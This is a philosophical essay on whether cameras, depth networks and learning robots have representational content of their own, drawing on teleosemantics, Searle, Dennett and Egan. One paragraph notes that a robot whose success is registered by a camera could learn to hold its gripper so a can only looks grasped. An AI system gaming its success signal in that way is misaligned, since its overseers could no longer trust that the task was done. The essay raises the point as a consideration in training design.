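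The variety of the training data also matters. Balthazar points out that Schulte's solution works only if the ancestors of today's animals used their constancy mechanisms. If they had lived under one unchanging light, each surface colour would always have produced the same stimulus, and selection could not have favoured responding to the colour over responding to the stimulus. Likewise, a white-balance network trained on scenes lit by only one lamp would have no history that favours the surface over the reading. Afifi and colleagues' network learned from scenes under many kinds of light, so there is a stronger case that it represents the lamp.

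Neander's theory has its own difficulty with depth networks. She holds that a state can represent only something that helps to cause it, and critics object that animals estimate distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. Depth networks seem to use such cues too. One example from Jiang and colleagues' tests is the objects on a table, whose presence is not caused by the table's distance.

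### Training without labels, and training on success

In self-supervised training, nobody supplies the right answers. For instance, engineers hide some patches of each photograph, and the network learns to fill them in from the rest. The standard now comes from the photographs, so the engineers have a smaller part in setting it. But the standard concerns pixels, so a network that fills in every hidden patch perfectly has done everything its training rewarded, whether or not any of its states represents a wall.

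In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory considers a similar case in language. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a network learns for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's and concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding for "cup" describes how people use the word, not cups themselves. By the same reasoning, the states of a network that fills in photographs might describe only which patches tend to go together.

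Neander's theory can give a different result. Suppose that one of the network's states varies with the distance of a surface, and that this variation helps the network fill in the hidden patches, because near surfaces cover far ones. The network then responds to the visible patches as a means of responding to distance, and uses its response to distance to predict the hidden patches. The visible patches are the proximal stimulus, so by Neander's rule the state represents distance. Experiments would be needed to find out whether trained networks have such states.

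A robot that learns from its own success has the best claim to functions that concern the world. If its visual estimate puts a can 10% too far away, the gripper closes on air. The robot's success depends directly on where the can is, not on a recorded distance, just as the frog's meal depends directly on where the fly is. People chose the task of grasping cans, but, as with the pigeons, their choice did not help determine which estimates worked.

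Something has to register that the robot has succeeded. If a camera does this, training will also favour holding the gripper in front of the can so that the can only looks grasped. A pressure sensor in the gripper would be less likely to register a false success. The training must also shape the visual estimate itself. In *FAR* and *F4R*, training may give functions only to the robots' movements.

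### Accuracy and fitness can come apart

Burge objects that no biological function can be a function to represent accurately, because selection preserves whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, and accuracy in itself is not a practical benefit. According to Altschul's *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem* (2015), Burge still holds that perceptual systems have a non-biological function of representing accurately.

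Suppose some rabbits hear 100 rustles in the grass, 5 of which come from a fox. Each run lowers their total fitness by 1 unit, and each death lowers it by 100. Rabbits with a crude detector run at every rustle and lose 100 units. A careful detector is never wrong, but it takes a second longer, and in 2 of the 5 cases the fox catches a rabbit. Rabbits with this detector lose 205 units, 5 from running and 200 from the two deaths. Selection therefore favours the crude detector, although 95 of its 100 alarms are false.

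Burge imagines an animal that sometimes flees when no predator is there. The exercise makes it fitter each time, so even its false alarms help it escape real predators later. Its detector misrepresents in these cases, but in Burge's view the detector has not failed in any biological sense.

Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, replies that Burge's argument relies on the false premise that a trait can have a biological function only if performing it is a benefit in itself. Matching the snow is a function of a polar bear's fur because it hides the bear from its prey, although it is not itself a benefit like eating or mating. Even pumping blood is useful only because of what the blood then does. Accuracy also helps animals indirectly, since a rabbit that sees the fox in the wrong place may run straight towards it. In the animal that benefits from false alarms, Graham says, the detector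 has two functions, just as the tongue serves for eating and talking. A false alarm performs the function of giving exercise but not that of representing danger.

Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, agrees with Burge that accurate indication and useful effects can occur separately, but explains how selection could still produce both. When selection preserves an internal state because it makes an animal flee from danger, the state acquires the functions of causing fleeing and indicating the danger. It can perform either without the other. Vicente adds that Burge's objection would also undermine his own account of mere sensing. A sensory state that only registers something can also fail to indicate it and still have useful effects, yet Burge explains these states by correlation and biological function.

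These replies answer the objection in its general form. Even the crude detector survived because of its 5 true alarms, so indicating foxes helps explain why rabbits have it. The replies do less to show how precise the content is, because selection only requires a detector to be good enough.

A version of the same objection applies to machines. Suppose a depth network is trained on photographs of a blank wall that all look the same, but the wall is 1 m away in half of them and 5 m away in the other half. The loss is the square of the error. If the network always answers 1 m, it is right half the time and 4 m out otherwise, so its average loss is 8. If it always answers 3 m, it is always 2 m out, so its average loss is 4. Training therefore favours 3 m, which is wrong every time. We could count that answer as accurate by saying that the output represents an average of the likely distances,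 but this changes the proposed content to fit what the training rewarded. If we always do that, we lose the possibility of error that functions were meant to provide.

Burge also objects that teleosemantics applies too widely. If having the function of indicating something is enough for representation, then a shiver represents low body temperature. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, answers by combining some of Burge's insights with a theory that, like Neander's, starts from what the producing system does. If perception requires both a function from selection or learning and a constancy, a shiver does not qualify because it has no constancy, and the white-balancing camera does not qualify because its constancy comes from a programmer's rule. A depth network whose output for a wall stays the same as the lighting changes may meet both requirements.

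### Swampman and copied networks

If content depends on history, two physically identical things can differ in content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, called Swampman, talks, walks round tables and avoids cliffs. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on standard teleosemantic theories none of his states represents anything, which many people find hard to believe.

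Unlike Swampman, a copied network owes its structure to past training. When a manufacturer installs a trained network on a million phones, each copy has its weights because those values reduced errors when the original was trained. Similarly, a newly hatched chick has a heart because hearts pumped blood in its ancestors. So if the original network has functions, its copies inherit them, even if they never learn anything themselves.

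The real analogue of Swampman is a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happen to match those of a trained network exactly. Afifi and colleagues' white-balance network has about 5,000 weights. If each takes 16 bits, an exact match is as unlikely as correctly predicting 80,000 coin tosses in a row, so it will never happen. But the thought experiment is clearer than Davidson's because it raises no questions about consciousness or a person's memories. The accidental network would estimate the colour of every lamp exactly as well as the trained one. On a historical theory, the trained network's worst estimate is an error, but the same output from the accidental network is neither right nor wrong.

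Someone who thinks content depends on history can point out that other categories do too. If chance produced a rock exactly like a dinosaur fossil, it would not be a fossil. But content is supposed to help explain what a system does, and the two networks do exactly the same things from the same internal causes.

Shea's answer makes the historical view easier to accept. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can come to represent things once Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Landau and Keren conclude that the lack of an evolutionary past need not prevent AI systems from representing things. They also list design as a source of function. The white-balancing camera would then count as having content again, but its function would depend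 on its designer's intentions.

On Shea's account, an accidental machine could acquire functions if it kept learning. A frozen network with accidental weights gets no feedback, so it would never acquire functions by learning, however many pictures it corrected. The model that Wang and colleagues built changes some of its weights as it finds its way through a maze. If its initial weights had been accidental, it could begin to acquire functions within its first few mazes.

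## The view that only minds have content of their own

On Shea's account, a robot that learns from feedback could have content of its own even if nothing in it understood or experienced anything. Many philosophers think instead that a visual mechanism without a mind has only the content that people give it, however consistent its responses are and however it acquired them. Some of them think it would need understanding to have content of its own, and others think it would need conscious experience.

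### A television camera in the Chinese Room

The best-known argument for this view began as an argument about language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room. People pass him Chinese symbols, and he uses a rule book in English to work out, from the shapes alone, which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

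One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the room has no contact with the world. If we put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, perhaps it would understand. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this, and the camera's input is just more symbols to him. He concludes that the robot has no states that are about anything and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

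The white-balancing camera is simple enough to run in this way. Suppose the man receives a slip of paper with the numbers 0.56, 0.4 and 0.2, follows the rule book, and passes back 0.714 and 2. He has corrected a picture for a warm lamp, but he could do this for years without finding out that the numbers had anything to do with light. Afifi and colleagues' network would give him far more arithmetic to do, but he still wouldn't know what the numbers meant. Training the network wouldn't help him either, because the book could include rules for changing the weights.

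### Does the whole system see?

Critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that our stomachs understand, since someone could describe digestion as information processing too.

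Searle's answer that the man could memorise the whole system works less well for vision, because the man can't memorise a camera. If the system includes a camera and robot limbs, it again has parts outside the man. Searle still denies that this larger system has any content. He argues that once we knew a man following rules explained everything the robot did, we would have no reason to attribute a mind to it. He thinks animals are different because we can't make sense of their behaviour without attributing minds to them, and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

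The man's ignorance is also better evidence about understanding than about representation. No single cell in a bee's brain knows anything about flowers. A tiny man who relayed signals between the cells would learn nothing about flowers either, but the bee could still see them. So a signal can be about something even if the part that handles it doesn't know what that thing is.

Searle would answer that brains have causal powers that programs lack. He allows that an artefact could have these powers too, perhaps with a chemistry unlike ours, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. So he claims that running a program is never enough for content, but he doesn't rule out a machine that sees. But he doesn't identify the causal powers that produce content, so it is hard to check whether a given machine has them.

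### Who reads the description?

We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle thinks we talk like this because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990) develops the idea by distinguishing intrinsic features from observer-relative ones. Pumping blood is an intrinsic feature of a heart, because the heart does it whatever anyone thinks. Being a chair is observer-relative, because a chair-shaped object found in nature would function as a chair only relative to people who used it as one. Searle argues that computation is also observer-relative, because a voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 only if someone treats it as one.

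Searle's reasoning about computers also applies to a camera. Someone has to treat its voltages as numbers and take those numbers to be about a lamp or a wall, so the camera's content is observer-relative and therefore derived. The vision scientist David Marr described human vision as a process that starts from a flat pattern on the retina and ends in a three-dimensional description of the world. Searle similarly asks who reads that description. When a car approaches, a vision program might print "There is a car coming toward me" for its user to read, whereas a person's brain produces a visual experience, which nobody has to read.

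*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) distinguishes two of Searle's claims. He first claimed that a machine's physical states don't determine what its symbols mean, and later that the machine has symbols only relative to an observer. Even if the later claim is true, it doesn't show that the camera's content is observer-relative. The voltage on the chip rises with the light whether or not anyone calls it a number, and theories like Neander's and Shea's start from relations of this kind. On these theories, the frog's visual state needs no reader, because it makes the tongue flick.

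### Getting out of the room

Anyone who accepts Searle's answer about the robot still has to explain how human beings see. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, accepts it and uses a camera to set out the problem. Light passes through a lens and hits an array of sensors, which outputs a string of bits. The grounding problem is how this string could come to represent an object for the system itself, and not just for an onlooker. Adding more symbols wouldn't help, because they would need a meaning too. Babies must have some solution to the problem, since they open their eyes and see enough to start learning.

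Müller suggests that babies need three things from birth: a will to learn about the outside world, an awareness of which input comes from which sense, and a mechanism that picks out objects and recognises them again. He argues only for the mechanism. It is "encapsulated", meaning that a person's beliefs don't affect it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even after you have measured them. The mechanism uses built-in rules, such as joining neighbouring elements and assuming that objects are continuous. Müller compares its output to the picture on a badly tuned television, where you can just make something out. Its states are nonconceptual, so an infant can have them before acquiring any concepts. They still present the world as being a certain way, and can therefore be incorrect.

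If Müller is right, visual states can be correct or incorrect at a stage of processing before conscious experience. But the man in Searle's room could follow the rule about joining neighbouring elements without knowing that his symbols stood for parts of an image. If a mechanism that follows such rules has content anyway, the man's ignorance was not a good objection to the robot. Otherwise, content must come mostly from the will to learn and the awareness of the senses. Müller regards the mechanism as only part of the solution. An engineer could build its rules into a camera, but it is much less clear how anyone would build in a will to learn about the world.

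Moisl (2023), in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, also accepts Searle's argument but thinks that a neural network could have content without an interpreter. One of his examples is a network that learns to compress images of the 26 letters, each drawn on a 12-by-12 grid, into a smaller set of numbers and then reproduce the images from those numbers. Letters with similar shapes on the grid produce similar internal states. Moisl proposes that internal states are about the things that cause them when the similarities among the states match the similarities among the things and the states affect what the system does.

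This leaves open whether the states are about letters or only about patterns of squares, and what would make one of them wrong. If a smudged F produces nearly the same state as an E, that state may accurately reflect how similar the two grids are.

### Content from conscious experience

According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, underived content comes from consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes several versions. The weakest is that some states have content just because of what it is like to be in them. Most supporters add that every other state with content gets it at least partly from conscious ones. If they are right, any content in a machine that wasn't conscious would be derived.

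The philosopher Charles Siewert argues that if it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped in front of you, the way things look to you is accurate or inaccurate without anyone having to interpret your experience. Brie Gertler objects that content and experience might go together because content produces experience, rather than the other way round.

Another argument is that only experience can make content determinate. You can think about a rabbit without thinking about undetached rabbit parts. But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a Martian who knew every physical fact about your brain and your surroundings couldn't tell which you were thinking about. Since you are definitely thinking about the rabbit, something other than those facts must make this so. Supporters of the theory say it is experience, because thinking about a rabbit feels different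 from thinking about its parts.

The same problem arises in a more practical case, when we ask whether the camera's corrected reading represents the wall or a quantity on the chip. On this view, no further physical fact about the camera or its history will settle the question. Human vision seems different, since someone who looks at a table experiences a table across the room, not a pattern on the retina.

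However, supporters of the argument must deny that consciousness is physical, which is controversial. They hold that the physical facts leave content open and that experience determines it. But if experience is itself physical, the physical facts determine the experience and therefore the content. Adam Pautz, who defends a version of the theory, rejects the argument for related reasons. Many philosophers also doubt that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts, and some deny that anyone's thoughts have underived content.

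Some supporters of this view hold that experience settles what colour vision represents, and that it represents simple qualities that are not reflectances or any other physical property. If they are right, a person who sees a red wall and a camera that accurately measures its reflectance represent different properties.

### Seeing without awareness

People with blindsight, which results from brain damage, can identify objects and act on what they perceive without being aware of perceiving anything. Müller counts this as perception without experience. Scientists also describe the dorsal stream, a brain pathway that helps guide movements such as reaching, as representing the surroundings, although its states don't seem to become conscious in anyone. If someone with blindsight reaches 5 cm to the left of a cup, it is natural to say that their visual system has misrepresented where the cup is.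 If that is right, content doesn't require experience, so a robot's lack of experience wouldn't rule out its having content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Some supporters of the theory deny that these states have content. They agree that the states vary with the surroundings and guide behaviour, and that scientists can usefully treat them as representations, but they deny that the states really are representations. Searle's view is similar. He holds that an unconscious state has content only if it is a disposition to have conscious states, and most of the unconscious states in theories of cognition are not such dispositions.

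Others suggest that these states are conscious even though the person is unaware of them. This reply makes the theory much harder to apply to machines, because a robot could then have experiences without any sign of being aware of them.

David Bourget argues that some unconscious states derive their content from conscious ones, and that low-level systems don't seem to represent anything when we imagine them outside the organism. On this view, exactly the same processing could involve a visual error when a blindsighted person reaches for something but not when a robot does. The view is consistent, but it depends on an intuition about isolated visual systems that people who think robots' states have content are unlikely to share.

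### Is underived content the mark of the mental?

Speaks pointed out that it takes an argument to show that only minds have underived content. In *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality*, Oreffo (2019) offers a three-premise argument that does not appeal to consciousness.

1. Everything mental is about something.
2. If something is mental and is about something, its content is underived.
3. Everything with underived content is mental.

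Together they imply that a state is mental if and only if it has underived content. Oreffo rejects the restriction to conscious states because we often explain what people do by beliefs they aren't thinking about at the time. You might throw seeds to some birds partly because you believe the birds will eat them, even if you aren't consciously thinking about that. Adams and Maher offered pains as mental states that are about nothing, but Oreffo argues that pains are directed at parts of the body.

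The third premise is the one that would exclude mindless machines. Oreffo supports it by arguing that each kind of non-mental representation has derived content. Words, traffic lights and musical notation depend on conventions, and conventions depend on people being aware of what they and others do. Pictures are a harder case because they seem to represent things by resembling them. But a spruce resembles a painting of it as much as the painting resembles the spruce, and the spruce doesn't depict the painting. Driftwood that looks like a spade may come to represent one when an artist exhibits it, although the wood hasn't changed. Oreffo concludes that what a picture depicts depends on the intention a well-informed viewer would attribute to its maker.

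These are all things that people make or display for others to look at or read. The camera's finished picture belongs with them, but a robot's estimate of a can's location does not, because the robot uses the estimate whether or not anyone looks at it. Someone convinced by Shea that the estimate has underived content could also accept the third premise and conclude instead that the robot has a very simple mind.

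To block that conclusion, we need an independent reason to think the robot has no mind. Oreffo notes that mental states represent things to the subject who has them, whereas a page of writing represents nothing to itself. In Oreffo's view, unconscious states also represent things to their subject, because the subject's other states can use their content immediately. But the program that moves the robot's gripper can also use the robot's estimate immediately, so this test doesn't clearly exclude the robot.

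### What would make the robot's estimate wrong?

On Searle's view, the camera, the depth network and the learning robot all lack content of their own if all they do is run programs, even though the robot has an arm and can learn.

On the consciousness version, whether a machine has content of its own depends on whether it is conscious. Hardly anyone thinks a white-balancing camera is conscious, however well it keeps colours constant. The depth network and the robot are harder to judge, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Evidence that the robot corrects its own errors or has the right training history would bear on its content only if it was also evidence that the robot is conscious.

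The experience would also have to be of the right kind. Suppose a robot felt something like discomfort when its battery ran low but had no visual experience. Its estimate of where the can was would then have content only if that content came from the discomfort, and it is hard to see how discomfort about a battery could give the estimate content about a can.

The usual form of the theory does not quite rule out content in a machine that isn't conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory covers all actual states with content but allows that other possible states might have content unconnected with consciousness. To rule out such machines in advance, a supporter has to show that only experience could give a state content. The argument about rabbits would show this if it worked, but only for those willing to deny that consciousness is physical.

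## The view that no content is underived, or that content is a way of describing

Burge, Shea and Searle disagree about which things have content of their own, but they all think that some things do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies this. He thinks that human thoughts and perceptions get their content the same way the states of a vending machine do. Frances Egan, another philosopher, thinks that a person's visual states, like a machine's, have accuracy conditions only relative to a description that someone finds useful. Other writers hold that visual processing, or a trained network, can work without internal representations. If any of them is right, it is a mistake to ask whether machines, like us, have real content.

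### A coin tester in Panama

Dennett (1988) argues against underived content in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, and his main example is a drinks machine shipped to Panama. He calls its coin tester a "two-bitser", after an old name for a quarter. Certain slugs put the tester into its accepting state as reliably as quarters do, and by the same laws of physics. Nothing inside the device determines whether it is a detector of quarters that sometimes wrongly accepts slugs or a detector of quarters-or-slugs that makes no errors. Only the intentions of its makers and users determine that.

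Suppose a two-bitser works in the United States for ten years and then, in Panama, accepts its first quarter-balboa, a local coin that it cannot tell from a quarter. For Dennett, whether it has correctly detected a balboa or mistaken one for a quarter depends on how it got to Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and its states begin to mean "balboa" only once someone sees that the device is useful and starts using it.

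Few philosophers object to this, because few think that a coin tester really means anything. Philosophers do object when Dennett applies the same rules to people. He imagines that Jones, who is used to seeing horses, travels to a planet that instead has "schmorses", which only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. When Jones looks at a schmorse, he could be described as wrongly believing that he sees a horse or as correctly believing that he sees a schmorse. Dennett says that Burge, Searle and Dretske all think there is a fact about which of these Jones believes, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks that if both interpretations fit equally well, there is nothing more to discover.

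### The robot and the genes

Dennett supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter couldn't move if someone built a motorway through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot. You won't be awake to guide the robot, so you design it to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and form alliances with other robots. Over the centuries, it may take up projects you never thought of, including some that are bad for you. On the view Dennett opposes, everything the robot seems to see or decide still has only derived content, because you built it for your own purposes.

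But biologists describe people in similar terms. In Richard Dawkins's account, animals are survival machines that evolved because they preserved their genes, and people can also pursue goals that do nothing for their genes. If this kind of origin makes the robot's content derived, it makes ours derived too, and Dennett accepts that conclusion. He thinks a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic content than one on paper. Either list gets its meaning from its role in a larger scheme of purposes.

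On Dennett's view, a camera differs from an eye only in degree. Programmers chose the camera's rule and natural selection shaped the eye, but in both cases we decide what a state represents by working out what the mechanism is for. Animals do far more with their eyes than cameras do with their readings, so we have more evidence about what the eye is for. But no further fact makes the eye's errors more real than the camera's.

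Dennett doesn't treat even the designer's intentions as final. Someone who tries to make a watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and he thinks we often learn more about a thing's function from what it does well than from its maker's plans. By that standard, the white-balancing camera estimates the colour of lamps, since it does this well in most rooms, and it was wrong about the red wall.

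Sometimes this method gives no single answer. Many animals, from fish to people, have nerve circuits that respond strongly to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before people built symmetrical things such as churches and bridges, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer, so the circuit in effect signals that something is looking at you. When a fish prepares to flee from a symmetrical piece of rubbish, the circuit has made a mistake if its signal means "something is looking at you", but not if it means "symmetry on the retina". Dennett prefers the first reading because it explains why the circuit is worth having, but he denies that there is one exactly right way to state the content.

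### Does natural selection have any content to pass on?

Natural selection has no thoughts or plans, so it is hard to see how human content could derive from it. Haugeland compared derived content to a photocopy and argued that a chain of copies must start with an original. Dennett's chain starts with natural selection, which seems to have no content to copy.

Dennett replies that selection can favour a trait for one reason and not another without representing either reason, as it did when it favoured hearts for pumping blood. He calls selection a "blind and unrepresenting source" of our own ability to represent. He thinks this is a good place for the chain of derivation to end, because a source that already had content would itself need explaining.

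This reply stops the regress, but it makes the word "derived" misleading. If selection has no content, people do not inherit their content from anything that has content, so human content is underived by the definition we have used. Millikan's theory uses much the same history to explain how underived content arises.

Dennett still disagrees with the realists about whether content is always definite. His view is plausible for the fish's circuit, but harder to accept for a person who looks at a table and is sure they are seeing a table and not a pattern on their retina. Dennett answers that we have no special authority about what our own states mean. The meaning of the two-bitser's state changed although nothing inside the device did, and he thinks the same could happen to us.

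The regress also matters for machines that learn. Dretske wrote to Dennett that an artefact could not have content of its own when it was created but could acquire it by learning. Dennett objected that if learning can produce such content within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to produce it in inborn mechanisms over many generations. He also thought that any line between the period when a state acquires its meaning and a later period when it can be wrong would be arbitrary. Freezing a depth network's weights seems to draw such a line, but engineers could resume training the next day, so the date of the freeze is little evidence of what the network's states mean.

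### What an edge detector computes

Egan's argument starts from the way scientists model vision. *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses a mechanism that Marr proposed for an early stage of seeing. The mechanism takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image, smooths out small fluctuations with a Gaussian, and uses a Laplacian to measure how quickly the slope of the brightness changes from place to place. The function it computes is called the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

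A simplified version for a single row of pixels shows how this finds an edge. To smooth the row, we replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Then, for each pixel, we add the two neighbouring values and subtract twice the pixel's own. (The row continues at the same brightness beyond both ends.)

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
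| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After smoothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Change in slope | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row changes from positive to negative between pixels 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. In Marr's model, these changes of sign, or zero-crossings, mark places where the image may contain an edge.

In Egan's terms, the mechanism's mathematical content is the numbers that its states stand for. The mechanism computes this function in the sense that its physical states can be matched with the function's inputs and outputs, so that the state for each input leads to the state for the right output. It would compute the same function wherever it was, even as part of an ear or in a brain kept alive in a vat.

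The numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the jump in brightness was caused by the edge of a table, a change of paint or the border of a shadow. A scientist who describes the zero-crossing as representing an edge gives it what Egan calls cognitive content. She regards this content as a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability the scientist wanted to explain, here seeing what is where.

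### Edges on one planet, shadows on another

To show how a gloss could change, Egan imagines a mechanism called Visua, which computes depth from disparities in the retinal image. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of things, so a textbook describes them as representing edges. Twin Earth has an identical mechanism, but light behaves differently there, and the states vary with shadows. Tracking shadows helps creatures there see what is where, so a local textbook would describe the same states as representing shadows.

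A publisher then asks for one textbook to sell on both planets. The author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers need an appendix to learn how the mechanism helps them see. The mathematics was the same in both editions, and Egan considers edgedows no less scientific than edges. The best choice of content depends on what the readers want to understand.

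On this account, whether a state is an error depends on the task. In poor light on Earth, a shadow may put the mechanism into the state that edges usually cause. It has computed its function correctly, but we call the result a mistake because we are explaining how people find edges. (A damaged mechanism could also output the wrong number, which would be an error in its mathematical content.)

Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* extends the view to beliefs and perceptual experience. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan writes that mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. On this view, no special relation has to hold between a state and what it represents, and the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Orlandi's 2026 review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains the book's comparison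 with measurement. When we say that something is 20 °C, we place it on a numerical scale, but we don't think it has a number inside it.

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan argues that representations are not fictions but internal states as real as genes, which have their effects whether or not anyone interprets them. Egan holds that only their content depends on our purposes.

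The white-balancing camera fits this account well, because it calculates its gains in the same way whatever is in front of the lens. An engineer explaining how the camera adjusts to different lamps can say that the gains represent the lamp's colour, and on that description the red wall caused an error. A technician testing the chip can say that the gains represent a ratio of readings, and on that description there was no error. Egan would say the same about the states behind human colour vision, so the camera's lack of a single correct description would not set it apart from us.

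### Is vision science's talk of accuracy literal?

Burge holds that vision science needs states that really are accurate or inaccurate. He says in a 1986 passage, which Dennett quotes, that he has seen "no sound reason" to treat psychology's use of content as "merely heuristic".

Dennett answers that Burge's own method counts against this realism. To work out what a visual state represents, Burge assumes that the animal has adapted well enough to get accurate information in normal conditions. This assumption runs into the disjunction problem, because a frog is never wrong if its state represents "a fly or a pellet or a dark moving spot". Dennett thinks that we can exclude such contents only by asking which content would be useful, and that this question, like the question of what the two-bitser's job is, may have no single definite answer. Burge could reply that accuracy has nothing to do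 with usefulness, but he would then need another way to exclude the wider contents.

Egan also discusses a blunter answer from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thinks that Burge misread Marr by confusing the theory with the informal remarks that introduce it. In Chomsky's view, it makes no sense to ask what a frog's internal state is a representation *of*. Egan agrees that the theory is distinct from its informal presentation, but she thinks the presentation is necessary because the scientist began by asking how people see what is where, and has to show that the mathematics answers that question.

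Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that scientists can separate the two so neatly. To find the signals that matter, brain researchers look for activity that varies with something in the experiment, such as a feature of an image, and provisionally treat that activity as representing the feature. They may later change their minds about which feature is represented or which signal represents it, for instance by deciding that the timing of nerve impulses matters and not just their rate. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too important in this process to be left out of the theory.

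In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that researchers need the feature and its causal link to the signal, both of which she includes in the theory. Provisionally attributing content may help them find the right signal, but this doesn't make the content part of what the signal is. She seems to be right, since someone could discover that the liquid in a glass tube rises with temperature before anyone decided to read the tube as a thermometer.

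### Can a gloss explain success?

If a robot reliably grasps cans, it is natural to say that it succeeds because its estimates of their positions are accurate. But a description that we add for our own convenience can't have helped it grasp them. Orlandi raises a similar worry about Egan's mathematical descriptions. A realist will ask why these descriptions predict the system's behaviour so well, and will answer that the system really has states with content.

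Egan thinks her theory already includes what the explanation needs. It contains both the mathematics and facts about the surroundings, for instance that sharp changes in brightness usually come from the boundaries of objects or from changes in paint or lighting. Together these explain why the edge detector works on Earth and why it might fail elsewhere. The same approach explains the robot's success without reference to accuracy. The robot's estimate varies with the can's position and the gripper moves according to the estimate, so the gripper closes on the can.

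Shea replies that correlations can explain how a system reliably produces an outcome, but not why the outcome counts as a success. A robot might knock cans over as reliably as it grasps them. For Shea, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind led the system to keep behaving that way, as when a robot keeps grasping cans because it got positive feedback for doing so.

Shea also thinks causal facts can narrow down content independently of anyone's interests. Suppose a rat has learned to reach food from one place in a maze, where there is a small black dot on the floor. A cell in its brain fires whenever the rat is there, so the firing correlates with both the place and the dot. But the route led to food because of where it started, and the dot made no difference. On Shea's theory, the cell therefore represents the place.

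Egan objects that history is only one of the relations a scientist might choose. Someone who wants to know how a frog's eye works today may have good reason to describe its state as representing a small dark moving thing, even if selection preserved the state because it led frogs to flies. Orlandi agrees that we may be unable to say exactly what such a state represents, but denies that the choice therefore depends on our interests.

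Shea's answer is stronger for systems that learn from their own results, because whether the rat's route led to food does not depend on what anyone wants to explain. But he admits that it may be indeterminate whether the frog's state represents a fly or a nutritious flying object, so our interests may still affect how we describe what it represents. The white-balancing camera gets no feedback that changes its rule, so Shea's argument gives no reason to reject Egan's description of it.

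### Vision without representations

In *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2020) argues that views like Egan's misdescribe scientific practice, turn into realism, or turn into the denial that there are representations. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* welcomes that denial, arguing that the deflationary arguments, if they work, give us reason to think that some cognition has no content.

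The psychologist James J. Gibson had already tried to explain vision without representations. As Egan explains in *Vision*, Gibson thought that the light reaching an observer contains patterns that stay the same as the observer moves, and that these patterns are enough to specify the size and shape of things. He thought the visual system could respond to them without inference or memory. Gibson said the system "resonates" to them, like a tuning fork, and critics complained that this was a metaphor rather than a mechanism.

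Orlandi has defended a related view, on which visual processing can be attuned to the world without representing it. A result that Egan discusses in connection with Marr shows how this could work. Marr's colleague Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points that do not lie in one plane are enough to determine the shape of a rigid object. A visual system that treats everything as rigid can therefore work out shapes quickly. It will usually be right, because most things are fairly rigid, but it will probably be wrong about wobbling jelly. Nothing in the system has to represent the fact that most things are rigid, as long as its processing suits a world in which they are.

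Burge can accept this, because he also denies that visual systems represent their own formation principles. He would say the *result* of the processing represents a shape. Anyone who also denies this would need to explain how the result can differ for a cube and a ball, and guide a hand accordingly, without representing either shape.

The governor of a steam engine suggests that such an explanation may be possible. As the engine speeds up, two spinning arms rise and partly close a valve, which slows the engine down. The angle of the arms varies with the speed and helps control it, but philosophers disagree about whether the angle represents the speed. Egan thinks we learn little from our intuitions about such devices, and that we should look instead at what theories of seeing or grasping need.

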